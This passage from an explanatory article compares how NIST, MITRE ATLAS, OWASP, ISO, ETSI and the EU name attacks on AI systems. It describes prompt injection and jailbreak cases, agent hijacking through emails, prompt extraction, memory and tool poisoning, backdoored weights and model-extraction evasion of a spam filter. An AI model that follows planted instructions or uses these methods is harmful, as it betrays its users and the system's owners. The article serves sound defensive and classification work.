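Vassilev and colleagues also misclassify some attacks. They list an attack on intrusion detectors in industrial control systems under availability poisoning. Operators retrain these detectors on recent data, so the attacker can imitate the signals of faulty sensors until the detector learns to overlook a real attack. The detector stays available throughout and gives the answer the attacker wants, which is how Vassilev and colleagues themselves describe an integrity violation. The Berkeley group classed a very similar attack, on a detector that monitors network traffic, as an integrity attack.

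Their account of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes is also doubtful. They describe it as a white-box attack by someone who knows the training data and the model, but the attacker in that experiment needed little more than a dictionary. A reader who trusted the label might wrongly conclude that keeping the filter's details secret would prevent the attack.

### The authors' case

Vassilev and colleagues call their terminology a "starting point for understanding and aligning on key concepts". The earlier versions offered the definitions only as an aid to understanding, so "aligning" is somewhat more ambitious. They also acknowledge that different groups of specialists use noticeably different terms and that somebody has to bridge the differences. The field was growing quickly as they wrote. The March 2023 draft mentions more than 5,000 papers from 2021 and 2022, and the 2025 edition mentions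 more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024.

NIST also explains that some attacks appear several times because the same technique can serve different goals. This justifies the four entries for prompt injection in the generative index, since an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers, obtain secrets or get past restrictions, and a single entry would hide three of those dangers. But it does not explain the numbering, which follows neither one identifier per technique nor one per goal: model poisoning has more than one identifier, and prompt injection has fewer than its four goals would require.

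A person who follows .037 to a passage on poisoning will notice the mistake and look elsewhere, but software that checks compliance, one of the uses Vassilev has in mind, would connect the wrong attack to the wrong mitigation. In the same slides he calls the taxonomy "a foundational standard", although NIST presents the document as voluntary guidance and it imposes no legal requirement. A company can adopt part of the taxonomy or correct the numbering for its own use, but its identifiers may then no longer match anyone else's.

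NIST has acknowledged one error, on page x of the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. In a note dated 3 June 2025 on the edition's web page, NIST said it may correct the error in a future update or revision. The note refers readers to a list of potential changes but doesn't describe the error. It might be the absence of .016 and .017, which would belong in the list of availability attacks on generative AI on that page. It cannot be the misplaced .037, which is on page xi.

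The future revision may not appear soon. Vassilev's slides from 2025 describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and name a next edition, "e202X". The two finished editions appeared 14 months apart, but a copy of NIST's page saved on 13 November 2026, almost 20 months after the second, showed no later edition. Developers who adopt the identifiers in the meantime have to decide for themselves what .037 covers, and they may reach different answers.

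## 2022–2026: prompt injection, jailbreaks and a wider meaning of poisoning

Although "prompt injection" names a means of attack and "jailbreak" names an effect, many authors use both terms for the same attacks. Some also now use "poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training a model.

### Instructions and data in one channel

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. A developer could turn it into a translation service by sending it an instruction to translate and the customer's text as one piece of text. That September Riley Goodside showed that if the customer's text was itself an instruction, such as an order to reply with a certain phrase, GPT-3 might obey it instead of translating it. It did so even when the developer's instruction warned about such tricks.

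A day later, the programmer Simon Willison called the flaw "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). A Twitter user had already suggested the phrase in May, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection", but Willison's post made the term popular.

A language model takes a single sequence of text as input and predicts what comes next. That sequence includes both the developer's instruction (now usually called the system prompt) and the customer's words. A developer can mark where one ends and the other begins, or train the model to give the system prompt more weight. The model then tends to treat the two differently, but neither measure guarantees that it will. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

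Willison recorded that the first fixes failed quickly. Goodside proposed putting the customer's text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a text that bypassed this. Others suggested asking a second model to look for attacks. Marco Buono defeated this with a text that also instructed the second model to report nothing. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the instruction and the input as separate parameters, but it still followed instructions in the input.

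### Direct and indirect injection

In these early examples, the attacker typed the text directly into the application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described "indirect" prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email or another source that the model will read. This often harms the model's user.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. Direct injection requires query access, and indirect injection requires control of a resource that the model reads. Usually, but not always, the direct attacker is the user and the indirect attacker is an outsider. Suppose a user copies a document into a chat window without noticing that its author has hidden instructions in it. The attacker is an outsider who controls the document, but the text arrives as user input. The NIST glossary defines indirect injection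 as working through control of a resource "rather than through user-provided input", and this attack involves both.

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes a third type, "triggered" injection, which takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system, such as the arrival of an email that activates an automated assistant. Triggered injection is defined by its timing, so the same attack can be both triggered and indirect.

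### Four pairs of definitions

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application's prompt joins untrusted text to trusted text.

The NIST glossary defines prompt injection in almost the same way but adds a wider class, the "direct prompting attack", for any attack the main user makes on a model through queries. This class includes direct prompt injection and jailbreaks, which overlap.

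OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists prompt injection (LLM01:2025) first among its 2025 risks for language-model applications. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that OWASP and MITRE both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but MITRE's July 2026 edition has a separate entry for jailbreaks. MITRE revised that entry in May 2026, so Pillar Security may have been describing an earlier version.

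| Source | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | How they are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's definitions | Joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt | Trying to subvert the safety filters built into a model | Different attacks |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Exploiting the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt | A user's attempt to get round restrictions on a model's outputs | Overlapping |
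| OWASP, according to Pillar Security | Manipulating a model's behaviour through crafted input | One form of this | Jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection |
| MITRE | Using malicious prompts to make a model act in unintended ways | Making a model override its safety behaviour, by prompts or by changing the model | Separate entries that overlap |

The last row implies that someone who downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing requests has jailbroken it in MITRE's sense, even without writing a hostile prompt. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention". It is not a jailbreak under their glossary, which defines jailbreaks as prompting attacks.

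### Three harmless cases

Three small incidents show where the definitions part.

- **Swearing.** A model's maker has trained it not to swear. A user, with no developer's prompt in the way, gets it to swear by presenting the request as dialogue for a play.
- **Rhyme.** A cookery site tells its assistant to answer in rhyme. A user gets it to answer in prose.
- **Café.** A user asks an assistant to compare local cafés. One café's web page contains a sentence asking AI assistants to rank it first, and the assistant does so.

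| | Swearing | Rhyme | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's definitions | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP, according to Pillar Security | Prompt injection (jailbreak) | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| MITRE | Jailbreak and direct prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

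The sources openly disagree only about the swearing. OWASP and MITRE count it as prompt injection because a crafted prompt changed the model's behaviour. Willison and the NIST glossary do not, because there was no trusted prompt to combine with the user's words.

Suppose instead that, in the second case, the cookery site had told its assistant to discuss only food, and a user got it to explain his tax return. Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts among the restrictions that a system's owner can impose, so they would call this both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. Willison would call it only prompt injection, because the rule came from the site and was not built into the model.

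Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so user input is usually joined to a trusted prompt. Willison's test rules out prompt injection when there is no such joining, but that doesn't make every attack on a joined prompt a prompt injection. The NIST wording deals with this better because it requires the attack to *exploit* the joining. If a user asks a chatbot to swear and the model's maker has added only a line telling it to be helpful, the request works just as well without that line, so it is only a jailbreak.

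Vassilev and colleagues depart from their own glossary. Their index lists the identifier NISTAML.018 as "Prompt Injection", but the text uses it for the section on all direct prompting attacks. The swearing case would therefore be labelled prompt injection, although it does not fit the glossary's definition. The same section describes safety training as a defence against "direct prompt injection". A later section lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, although the glossary limits jailbreaks to attacks by the main user. Two people using the document to count the same incidents could get different totals.

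### How far the comparison with SQL goes

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the database may run that command, which could, for example, delete its list of users. The standard protection is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database treats it only as a name, whatever characters it contains.

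Others immediately adopted the comparison, which correctly explains the cause of both attacks. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) observed that many exploits depend on getting a system to treat a user's data as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that a "similar flaw" underlies both attacks.

The comparison with SQL injection is less helpful for finding a fix. Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would take instructions and data separately and treat them differently, but did not know whether anyone could build one. Within four days, his *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) said that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to his first post saying that the equivalent of a parameterised query looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of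 language models.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection had become dangerous. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains that protections against SQL injection depend on separating data from instructions, which language models cannot tell apart. Mitchell (2025), in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*, reports the agency's concern that many developers were wrongly comparing the two. A developer who expects a complete fix may install a filter, consider the problem solved and give the model access to confidential files.

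Security writers had already used the comparison with SQL injection to publicise the NCSC's own advice, as in ThreatDown's report on an earlier warning, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. David C also accepts part of the comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes him calling SQL injection "illustrative of a recurring problem", the mishandling of data and instructions.

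NIST and the NCSC therefore disagree less than their wording suggests. Vassilev and colleagues compare only the causes, and they too advise developers to assume that some injections will succeed. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, David C wants developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies", programs that act with someone else's authority and that outsiders can mislead. Vassilev and colleagues suggest dividing work among several models with different permissions. For example, a model that reads web pages might have no access to the user's email.

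The analogy also obscures a difference in purpose. A database never needs to execute a username as a command, but a user may tell an assistant to do what Anna asks in her latest email, which makes the email data that the assistant is supposed to follow. Even a model that could recognise every instruction in a document would still have to work out which ones its user wanted it to follow.

David C defines prompt injection as what happens when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then rely on the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. By this definition, prompt injection is a fault in an application, which an auditor could find before anyone had attacked it. MITRE's definition, by contrast, requires someone to have written a malicious prompt.

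### Agent hijacking and prompt extraction

The café's request can do little harm if the assistant only writes text. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching the web or sending an email, and adds the results to the next prompt. Each result is another place where an attacker can leave instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her invoices to a stranger. The model treats this instruction as part of its task and calls the email tool, which sends the invoices. Vassilev and colleagues call this hijacking, because the agent performs the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. They also describe an email that could spread like a computer worm by making an assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book.

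Agent hijacking is a result of prompt injection rather than an alternative to it. A backdoor in the model could also cause hijacking, and a company would not find the backdoor by inspecting its emails.

"Prompt extraction" is also named after the result. The attacker obtains the system prompt or other model input that the user is not supposed to see. Willison called this leaking a prompt and gave the example of a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. When somebody asked for its original instructions, it revealed that it had been told to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

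System prompts can be valuable because a company may have spent a long time refining them, but they are not always hard to obtain. Vassilev and colleagues report that for certain combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed questions recovered over 60% of the prompts. Attackers don't always need to question the model, so a company that blocked every prompt injection could still lose its prompts. MITRE lists reading the system prompt from a configuration file as one method, and Vassilev and colleagues mention PromptStealer, which works out the prompt behind a computer-generated picture from the picture itself.

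### Poisoning without training

Some authors use "poisoning" more broadly than the NIST glossary does, to include tampering with material that is given to a model after training. One example is the document store in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

MITRE has added several entries of this kind since 2025.

| MITRE's term | Added | What the attacker alters | How long the effect can last |
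|---|---|---|---|
| RAG poisoning | March 2025 | Documents that the system searches | Until somebody removes them |
| Context poisoning, memory | September 2025 | Notes that an assistant keeps between conversations | Into later conversations |
| Context poisoning, thread | September 2025 | Messages in a continuing conversation | For the rest of the conversation |
| Tool data poisoning | November 2025 | Information that an honest tool fetches | Until somebody corrects it |
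| Tool poisoning | March 2026 | A tool's description, program or responses | While the agent uses the tool |

In memory poisoning, the effect can come months after the attack. An assistant reads a document containing an instruction to remember a false preference, and stores that preference. The application later adds it to the prompt of an unrelated conversation, where it looks like something the user once said. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Google's Gemini. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and Gemini notified users when it updated its memory.

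If an agent takes part in a group chat, one person's message can poison the thread and change how the agent later answers everyone else.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on document stores as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads. They still call the technique "knowledge base poisoning", which contradicts their definition of poisoning. They have no separate entries for memory or tool descriptions, but an outsider's changes to either would count as indirect injection by the same reasoning.

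"Poisoning" is the better word for a planted false fact, and "injection" for a planted command. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions from a collection of leaflets, and an attacker adds two of his own. The first gives the wrong visiting hours. The second tells the assistant to end every answer with an advert. MITRE classifies both as RAG poisoning and recognises that such documents may contain prompt injections, as the second one does. NIST's scheme classifies both as indirect prompt injection. However, two of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list for it, removing instructions from outside documents and telling the model to disregard them, would not help with the first leaflet, which contains no instructions.

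MITRE divides tool poisoning by the part of the tool that the attacker changes. With a weather tool, an attacker could write instructions to the agent in the tool's description, make its program secretly copy the user's location, or have it return a message for the agent along with the forecast. The description and the returned message reach the model as text, but the copying is hidden in the program, so a filter that checks only prompts would miss it.

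MITRE does not classify an attack as tool poisoning if a tool that works as intended fetches hostile material. The category for the café's sentence therefore depends on where the agent finds it. It may be a "drive-by compromise" on the café's website, but it would be tool data poisoning in a database that the agent's tools consult. In both places it is also an indirect prompt injection.

In all these attacks, as in the poisoning of training data, the attacker plants material in advance, and it harms people who later use the system normally. But a model that has learned from poisoned data may need retraining, while the remedy for a poisoned memory is to delete its entry from a database. Replacing the model would leave that entry in place.

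### Whether to merge the terms

Pillar Security concedes that classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection is logical, since both manipulate a model through crafted input, and that it simplifies a taxonomy. Kiribuchi and colleagues merge the terms. The methods do overlap. Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers can use similar wording in direct and indirect injections, and that many defences based on language models are meant to stop both. An investigator with only the hostile text may also be unable to tell who wrote it or why.

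The case for separating prompt injection from jailbreaks is that they have different causes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, jailbreaks work because a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, or because the safety training may not cover every form of request the model understands, such as one in a less common language. Neither reason depends on mixing instructions with data. If engineers could perfectly separate instructions from data, the café's sentence would have no effect, but the user could still get the model to swear, because he is entitled to give it instructions. With perfect safety training, the model would never swear, but it would still recommend the café, because recommending a café is not objectionable.

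A defender who treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing can buy the wrong product. Pillar Security complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. A filter that detects requests for dangerous information would probably let through a polite injected instruction to forward an invoice.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies monitor users for direct prompt injection and consider banning those who seem malicious. In an indirect attack, the hostile text appears in the session of a user who may have only asked for a summary, so a company that banned users after any prompt injection would sometimes ban the victim.

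Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* goes further and blames several breaches in 2025 on organisations that defended against both attacks in the same way. This is weak evidence that terminology was to blame, because Promptfoo and Pillar Security both sell security products and a breach rarely has only one cause. People do confuse the two terms, though. A writer for the teaching site Learn Prompting changed his account of them after reading an exchange between Goodside, Willison, Greshake and others.

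An incident record can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the route and the result separately. If the café's web page made the assistant swear at the user, the route would be an indirect prompt injection and the result would be a breach of the model's safety training. Both labels fit MITRE's terms, but only the first fits the NIST glossary, because the person who wrote the page was not the user.

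## 2020–2026: one attack in the vocabularies of MITRE, OWASP, ISO, ETSI and the EU

An investigator who records the route and the result of an attack separately still has to choose whose terms to use. Besides NIST, the main candidates are MITRE, OWASP, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European standards body ETSI and the European Union. Their lists match only partly because they list different kinds of things. For example, MITRE collects what attackers do, while the EU's AI Act sets out what the makers of certain systems must guard against. The attack on Proofpoint's email filter fits some of these schemes easily and others hardly at all.

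### One case with three numbers

Researchers at Silent Break Security built the copycat model from the scores in Proofpoint's email headers and used it to get malicious mail past the live filter. They presented their work in 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference.

The case appears in at least three public registers: as CVE-2019-20634 in the CVE register of software vulnerabilities, as AML.CS0008 in MITRE's ATLAS, and as AVID-2023-V009 in AVID, a database of weaknesses in AI systems. None of these identifiers indicates the type of attack.

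AVID (2023) repeats MITRE's description word for word, including the doubtful statement that CVE-2019-20634 is a "code repository". That phrase describes Proof Pudding, the researchers' own software, but the vulnerability register uses the number for the weakness in Proofpoint's product. A customer who relied on the description might search its network for the researchers' code instead of asking Proofpoint about the scores.

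### What each body lists

ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, began in 2020. MITRE launched its website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS presents a case as a series of steps, each with a technique and the tactic it serves. The Proofpoint case has five steps, under the tactics "AI Model Access", "Discovery" and "AI Attack Staging", according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, an unofficial copy of MITRE's record.

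Two ATLAS techniques could describe the copying, "Extract AI Model" (AML.T0024.002) and "Train Proxy via Replication" (AML.T0005.001). Their entries use almost the same words to describe training a copy on a model's answers, but an attacker extracts a model to steal intellectual property or avoid paying for queries, and trains a proxy to prepare another attack. The unofficial copy lists no step under "Exfiltration", the tactic for stealing information, so MITRE seems to have treated the copy of Proofpoint's filter as a proxy. If so, a search for cases of "Extract AI Model" would miss this one.

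NIST classifies attacks mainly by objective, so this case falls under two identifiers. Copying the model is model extraction (NISTAML.031), a privacy attack, and the emails are black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), an integrity attack. No identifier connects the two, although the researchers used the copy to evade the original.

OWASP lists risks to applications. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise its 2025 list for clear, practical guidance, but point out that it is not meant to classify attackers' techniques and deals mainly with language models. The list therefore has no entry for a filter that scores the words in an email.

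An attack that wastes computing power has different names depending on what each vocabulary classifies. Suppose someone sends a chatbot requests that take an unusual amount of processing. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack. MITRE has separate entries for attackers who want to degrade or shut down the service ("Denial of AI Service") and those who want to run up the owner's bill ("Cost Harvesting"). OWASP calls the risk "unbounded consumption", which refers to the application's lack of limits and could apply even if nobody meant any harm.

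ISO/IEC 27090 is ISO's standard on security threats specific to AI. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent summary, counts at least a dozen threats. The standard spends about a page on each, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The Proofpoint case would come under "model stealing" and "evasion". The standard also has a clause on how mitigations interact, which is useful here because hiding the scores would hinder both the copying and any evasion that depended on the copy.

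ETSI's EN 304 223 sets security requirements for AI systems, so it treats the case as a requirement that somebody may have failed to meet rather than as a kind of attack. ETSI defines its vocabulary in a separate 28-page document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act creates legal duties for high-risk AI systems and uses separate terms for "data poisoning", "model poisoning", "adversarial examples or model evasion" and "confidentiality attacks". iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for a draft European standard on the security of high-risk systems, uses the same terms and briefly explains most of them. The researchers' emails were adversarial examples, and copying the filter was presumably a confidentiality attack. Although the Act's terms fit this attack, the Act probably wouldn't require anyone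 to prevent it, because a spam filter is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

| Vocabulary | What it lists | Copying the filter | Getting mail past the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Attacks, by objective | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025 |
| MITRE, July 2026 edition | Attackers' techniques | Train Proxy via Replication, AML.T0005.001, or Extract AI Model, AML.T0024.002 | Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 |
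| OWASP's 2025 list | Risks to language-model applications | No term fits | No term fits |
| ISO/IEC 27090, according to IsecT | Threats, with guidance | Model stealing | Evasion |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements | No attack class; a requirement not met | No attack class; a requirement not met |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Legal duties | Confidentiality attack, probably | Adversarial examples or model evasion |

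Most of these vocabularies have no good term for the weakness that made the attack possible, which was that the product disclosed scores in the headers. ATLAS can record the attacker's discovery of these scores as a step in the attack. The draft European standard mentions "model flaws", but the fault was in what the product disclosed, not in the model. The scores were probably the easiest part to fix. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend giving users only the model's decision, without a confidence score, to make extraction harder. Withholding scores would not make a filter safe from evasion, since Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past their filters without any feedback.

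### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and membership inference

Anyone who wants to compare the bodies' definitions in full has to pay for ISO's. DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the final draft for €233.60 or more (*ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026). Free summaries give the standard's scope, headings and main threats, but the advice on each threat is in the paid text, along with an annex that relates attacks to a system's assets and life-cycle stages.

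The table compares the three bodies that name attacks on any kind of AI system. The ISO column follows IsecT's summary, and the explanations in the EU column come from the draft European standard.

| Attack | MITRE, July 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090, according to IsecT | EU terms, with the wording in iTeh Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | "Evade AI Model": altered data that the model misidentifies, or a deepfake that it takes for real. Predictive AI only | "Evasion": misleading the system with crafted "training or prompt inputs" | "Adversarial examples or model evasion": inputs designed to cause a mistake |
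| Poisoning | "Training Data Poisoning" and "Poison AI Model". Tampering with documents, memory or tools has other names | "Poisoning", which covers both data and models | "Data poisoning" of the training dataset; "model poisoning" of "pre-trained components used in training" |
| Model extraction | "Extract AI Model": training a copy on the model's answers. Excludes stealing the file | "Model stealing": taking the model, its training data or its prompts | No separate term; "confidentiality attacks" |
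| Membership inference | "Infer Training Data Membership": includes facts about the training data as a whole | Listed together with model inversion | No separate term; "confidentiality attacks" |

Definitions of evasion differ most in borderline cases. MITRE limits its entry to predictive AI, as NIST's index does. But MITRE also records Skynet, prototype malware that contained a hidden instruction for any language model examining it to report no malware. The instruction did not work on the models the security firm Check Point tested. If it had worked, the malware would have evaded a detector built on generative AI, which MITRE's entry does not cover. The EU wording is not limited to predictive AI, but it requires a "mistake", so a request that only makes a model run for an hour would not qualify if the answer were right.

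IsecT's mention of training inputs is odd, because most sources would call a crafted training input poisoning. Either the standard defines evasion unusually broadly or the summary is imprecise. Checking would require the paid text of the standard.

The EU's definitions of poisoning miss one kind of backdoor. Suppose a supplier inserts a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model by hand, as Gu and colleagues allowed, and the buyer uses the model without training it further. This is neither data poisoning nor model poisoning, because nobody changed a training dataset and the model was not a component "used in training". It would count as model poisoning if the buyer had trained the model further on their own data. A regulator might still treat it as a "model flaw". MITRE's "Poison AI Model" covers the attack because it includes changing weights directly. But it also includes training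 a model on poisoned data, so it overlaps with MITRE's other poisoning entry. One attack can appear under both, and adding up their totals would count it twice.

"Model stealing" has the widest scope of the extraction terms. If IsecT's summary is right, it includes copying a company's prompts, even if the attacker could not reproduce any of the model's weights. MITRE's entry covers only copies made from a model's answers, and MITRE classes downloading the model file as "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". ATLAS also includes distillation, which NIST's index lacks. According to the ATLAS entry on services that resell access to AI models, attackers can use these services for exfiltration "via distillation". The entry cites Anthropic's accusations against its Chinese competitors. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that many providers forbid customers to distil their models.

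MITRE's entry for membership inference (AML.T0024.000) also covers inferring "global characteristics" of the training data, a separate attack that other authors call property inference. A guarantee against membership inference does not limit property inference, so a supplier who had proved only such a guarantee could not claim protection against the whole entry.

ISO divides the subject in yet another way. IsecT describes a companion standard on privacy, still a draft in early 2026, that lists membership inference, training-data extraction, model inversion and poisoning. Membership inference and poisoning therefore appear in both ISO's security vocabulary and its privacy vocabulary.

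### From "ML model" to "AI model"

MITRE has changed its term for the targets in ATLAS from "ML models" to "AI models". Kiribuchi and colleagues used the older names when they matched their categories to ATLAS in 2025, so comparing their list with the current ATLAS shows what has changed.

| Number | Name in the 2025 guide | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0024.002 | Extract ML Model | Extract AI Model |
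| AML.T0020 | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
| AML.T0018 | Backdoor ML Model | Manipulate AI Model |
| AML.T0018.001 | Backdoor ML Model: Inject Payload | Modify AI Model Architecture |
| AML.T0019 | Publish Poisoned Datasets | Missing; another entry refers to "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets", AML.T0115.000 |

Changing "ML" to "AI" made little difference to the meaning. In principle "AI" also covers programs that follow hand-written rules, but the entries still deal with training data, weights and queries. MITRE has left some instances of "ML" unchanged, such as "modified ML artifacts" in its description of the tactic "Persistence".

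A stable number lets readers find a technique's current entry even when a source uses an old name. A report that cites AML.T0024.002 as "Extract ML Model" still leads to the right technique. ATLAS's own entry on compromised data still refers to AML.T0020 by an old name, "Poison Training Data", but the link works because it contains the number.

The meaning of a number can change, however. AML.T0018 once named backdoors and now covers any manipulation of a model, so an analyst who counted its uses over several years might mistake the change of definition for a rise in backdoors. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched AML.T0018.001 to malicious code hidden in a model file. That cross-reference is now wrong, because the number refers to changes in a network's structure, such as added or removed layers, and hidden code has its own entry, AML.T0018.002.

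Even a technique's number can disappear. The July 2026 edition goes from AML.T0018 and its sub-techniques straight to AML.T0020, so anyone with an old record under AML.T0019 has to recognise the technique from its name, although the number is supposed to identify it.

ATLAS also gives each entry a longer code for use by software. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, has an older copy of the ATLAS data, called *mitre atlas attack pattern*. Its entry for the technique "Journals and Conference Proceedings" has the same AML number as the entry in MITRE's July 2026 edition but a different long code, which CIRCL may have assigned itself. A program that compared the long codes would treat this one technique as two.

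Some new names also describe a different aspect of the attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The word "Compromise" made it clear that something had gone wrong. Agents invoke tools in ordinary use, so readers can recognise the new name as an attack only from its place in a catalogue of attacks.

### A guide with eleven types

In the 2025 guide *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi and colleagues tried to simplify this terminology. They took attacks and their effects from NIST, MITRE, OWASP, academic surveys and recent conference papers. They located each attack on a diagram of a typical AI system, grouped attacks that worked in similar ways, and linked each group to its effects. They ended up with eleven types of attack and a separate list of eleven types of impact.

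| Type of attack | Impacts in the guide's lookup table |
|---|---|
| Model extraction | Model leakage |
| Gathering information about training data | Training-data leakage |
| Model poisoning | Faulty explanations of the model's decisions; wasted computation |
| Data poisoning | Model malfunction |
| Evasion | Model malfunction; faulty explanations |
| Energy-latency attack | Wasted computation |
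| Prompt stealing | Leakage of a user's input |
| Prompt injection | Leakage of application, input or internal data; corruption of internal data; bypassed safeguards; system compromise |
| Code injection | System compromise |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Bypassed safeguards |
| Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory chips | Model leakage; model malfunction |

Where an attack has several names, Kiribuchi and colleagues mostly choose the one that describes its mechanism. The benefit is clearest for prompt injection, which has six of the eleven impacts but needs only one entry. They complain that NIST's "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe identical attacks. In the Proofpoint case, the guide classifies the copying as model extraction, which led to model leakage, and the emails as evasion, which led to model malfunction. It adds that attackers often use extraction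 to prepare for evasion.

The names only partly follow the rule. "Rowhammer" describes a mechanism, but "evasion", "model extraction" and "prompt stealing" describe what the attacker achieves. Kiribuchi and colleagues admit that they kept familiar terms where no established alternative existed. Separating attack from impact adds little when the two are nearly the same, as with model extraction and model leakage.

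A bigger weakness is that the lookup table can mislead people who use it to investigate a fault. Someone whose sign classifier has misread a stop sign would look under "model malfunction" and find data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, but not model poisoning, although a supplier who puts a backdoor in the weights can cause the same error. The table also gives only one cause of training-data leakage, while the guide's own literature review links leakage to model poisoning, data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning as well. The table's links come from published experiments, so a missing link does not rule out an attack.

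### One vocabulary or several with mappings

*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a box-ticking exercise. Cunningham and Dotter say shared language helped to transform traditional cybersecurity, and that AI needs the same. Both claims are plausible, but they are based on experience rather than measurement, and Cunningham and Dotter work for the body that publishes ATLAS.

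A single vocabulary would also avoid losing information in translation. Suppose a company records an attack as AML.T0018.000, "Poison AI Model", and a customer asks for the NIST identifier. The tables in Kiribuchi and colleagues' guide link that technique to both model poisoning and data poisoning. They then link model poisoning to three NIST identifiers and data poisoning to five, so the company has eight candidates. To choose one, it must go back to the evidence and find out how the attacker got in and what harm resulted, because the ATLAS number does not record either.

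A blank in a mapping can also mislead readers into thinking that a source overlooked an attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no NIST counterpart for adversarial fine-tuning, but the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues does describe fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, without giving it an identifier.

MITRE maintains both ATLAS and ATT&CK, but its mapping between them appears to contain an error. ATLAS gives many of its techniques the number of a related technique in ATT&CK. "Serverless", which concerns renting a kind of cloud computing, and "AI Service Proxies", which concerns reselling access to AI models, both have the ATT&CK number T1583.007. The number fits the description of "Serverless", so its use for "AI Service Proxies" may be a copying error.

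One argument for keeping several vocabularies is that they have different uses. A security team needs to know that an attacker collected scores, built a copy of the model and tested emails on it, because the team can try to interrupt each step. Legal terms have to remain applicable when attackers invent other steps. "Confidentiality attacks" is too general to help an engineer much, but it can cover a form of model copying that nobody has thought of yet. Replacing it with a list of ATLAS techniques would make the legal duty more precise, but the list would be out of date within months.

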